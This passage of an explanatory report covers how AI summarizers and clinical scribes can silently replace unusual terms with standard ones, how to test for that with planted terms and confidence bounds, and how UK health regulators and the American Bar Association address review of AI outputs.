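If the scanned text puts a patient's heartbeat on the wrong side, no check that relies on that text will catch the error. A clinic that works from scans needs at least one check against the original page and another that compares the summary's meaning with the scanned text. Using both kinds would help more than adding more checks of one kind.

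### Testing a system with planted terms

Before relying on a system, an organization can run the paired test on its own documents. A test of cure periods might use 10 business days, 45 days and 60 days, because a system could handle one unusual value correctly and still get others wrong.

When a term is altered, the details that depend on it must change too, or the document will contain what *Better Call CLAUSE* calls an in-text contradiction. Some pairs should also omit a standard exception, so that the check can distinguish a bias toward the default from simple deletion.

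Testers should run both versions through the complete process, including scanning or recording, with the checks switched on. They should then count how many changes reach the final summary without being flagged, and how many of those replace an unusual detail with the standard one. They should also count false alarms on the ordinary versions, since reviewers will stop reading a list that flags everything.

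To test the checks or the reviewers alone, staff can plant errors in finished summaries, for example by changing 4.5 mg to 50 mg. This needs fewer documents because each one contains an error. For comparison, some of the planted errors should change a standard detail to an unusual one.

A perfect result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a system passes 100 planted cases without a miss. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

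p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A test of 100 atypical cases with no misses supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system misses no more than about 3% of such cases. At that rate, a firm that summarized 2,000 atypical terms a year could still receive about 60 with undisclosed changes. For large tests without a miss, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing a limit of 1% takes about 300 cases and 0.1% takes about 3,000. One miss in 100 cases raises the limit from 3% to 4.7%.

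The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 100 terms come from ten contracts and the system tends to get a whole contract right or wrong, the test may provide little more evidence than ten cases would. With no misses in ten cases, the true miss rate could still be up to 26%. The result also applies only to terms like those planted, and a new version of the model requires a new test.

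### What regulators and professional bodies require

English health organizations have the most detailed instructions for AI scribes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. They must also prepare a safety case and a hazard log, audit clinical documentation, and monitor performance independently of the manufacturer. The guidance tells them to ask suppliers for evidence of error and omission rates, and warns that users may rely too heavily on the software.

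The guidance lists inaccurate transcription, missing information and misunderstood context as problems. One example is software that records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. That would be a silent change, but the guidance treats it as a general documentation error and doesn't call for a separate check of unusual details.

In July 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decided that many scribes fall outside its medical device rules. According to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only transcribes or summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses, or if the manufacturer advertises that it guides treatment, even when the software is otherwise identical. NHS England announced the guidance the same day in a letter to hospital trusts,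 *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

The MHRA describes invented output as a well-known hazard and expects manufacturers to reduce it through design before relying on warnings. But its guidance doesn't cover the safe use of products that aren't medical devices, such as ordinary AI scribes, so the main safeguard for those is still the clinician's review.

Doctors' organizations have objected to the MHRA's decision on AI scribes. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that scribes don't just record, but also select what is important enough to include. The college warns that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a complaint that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

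The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is the main national guidance on AI for American lawyers, though it is only advisory. It makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts need not reread them all after comparing a smaller set with their summaries and finding the summaries accurate.

An article in the National Law Review criticizes the opinion for letting lawyers review a tool's output less because of past experience with it. Models and their safeguards change often, and the opinion itself calls them "a rapidly moving target". A small sample may also contain no atypical terms, so planting some would make the lawyer's comparison much more informative.

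None of these documents specifically addresses silent changes. Their general duties to review outputs and monitor accuracy cover a wrong dose or deadline, but they don't require software to keep an unusual value in the source's words or to mark where it has changed one. A hospital or law firm that wants those safeguards has to write them into its own procedures or its contract with the supplier.
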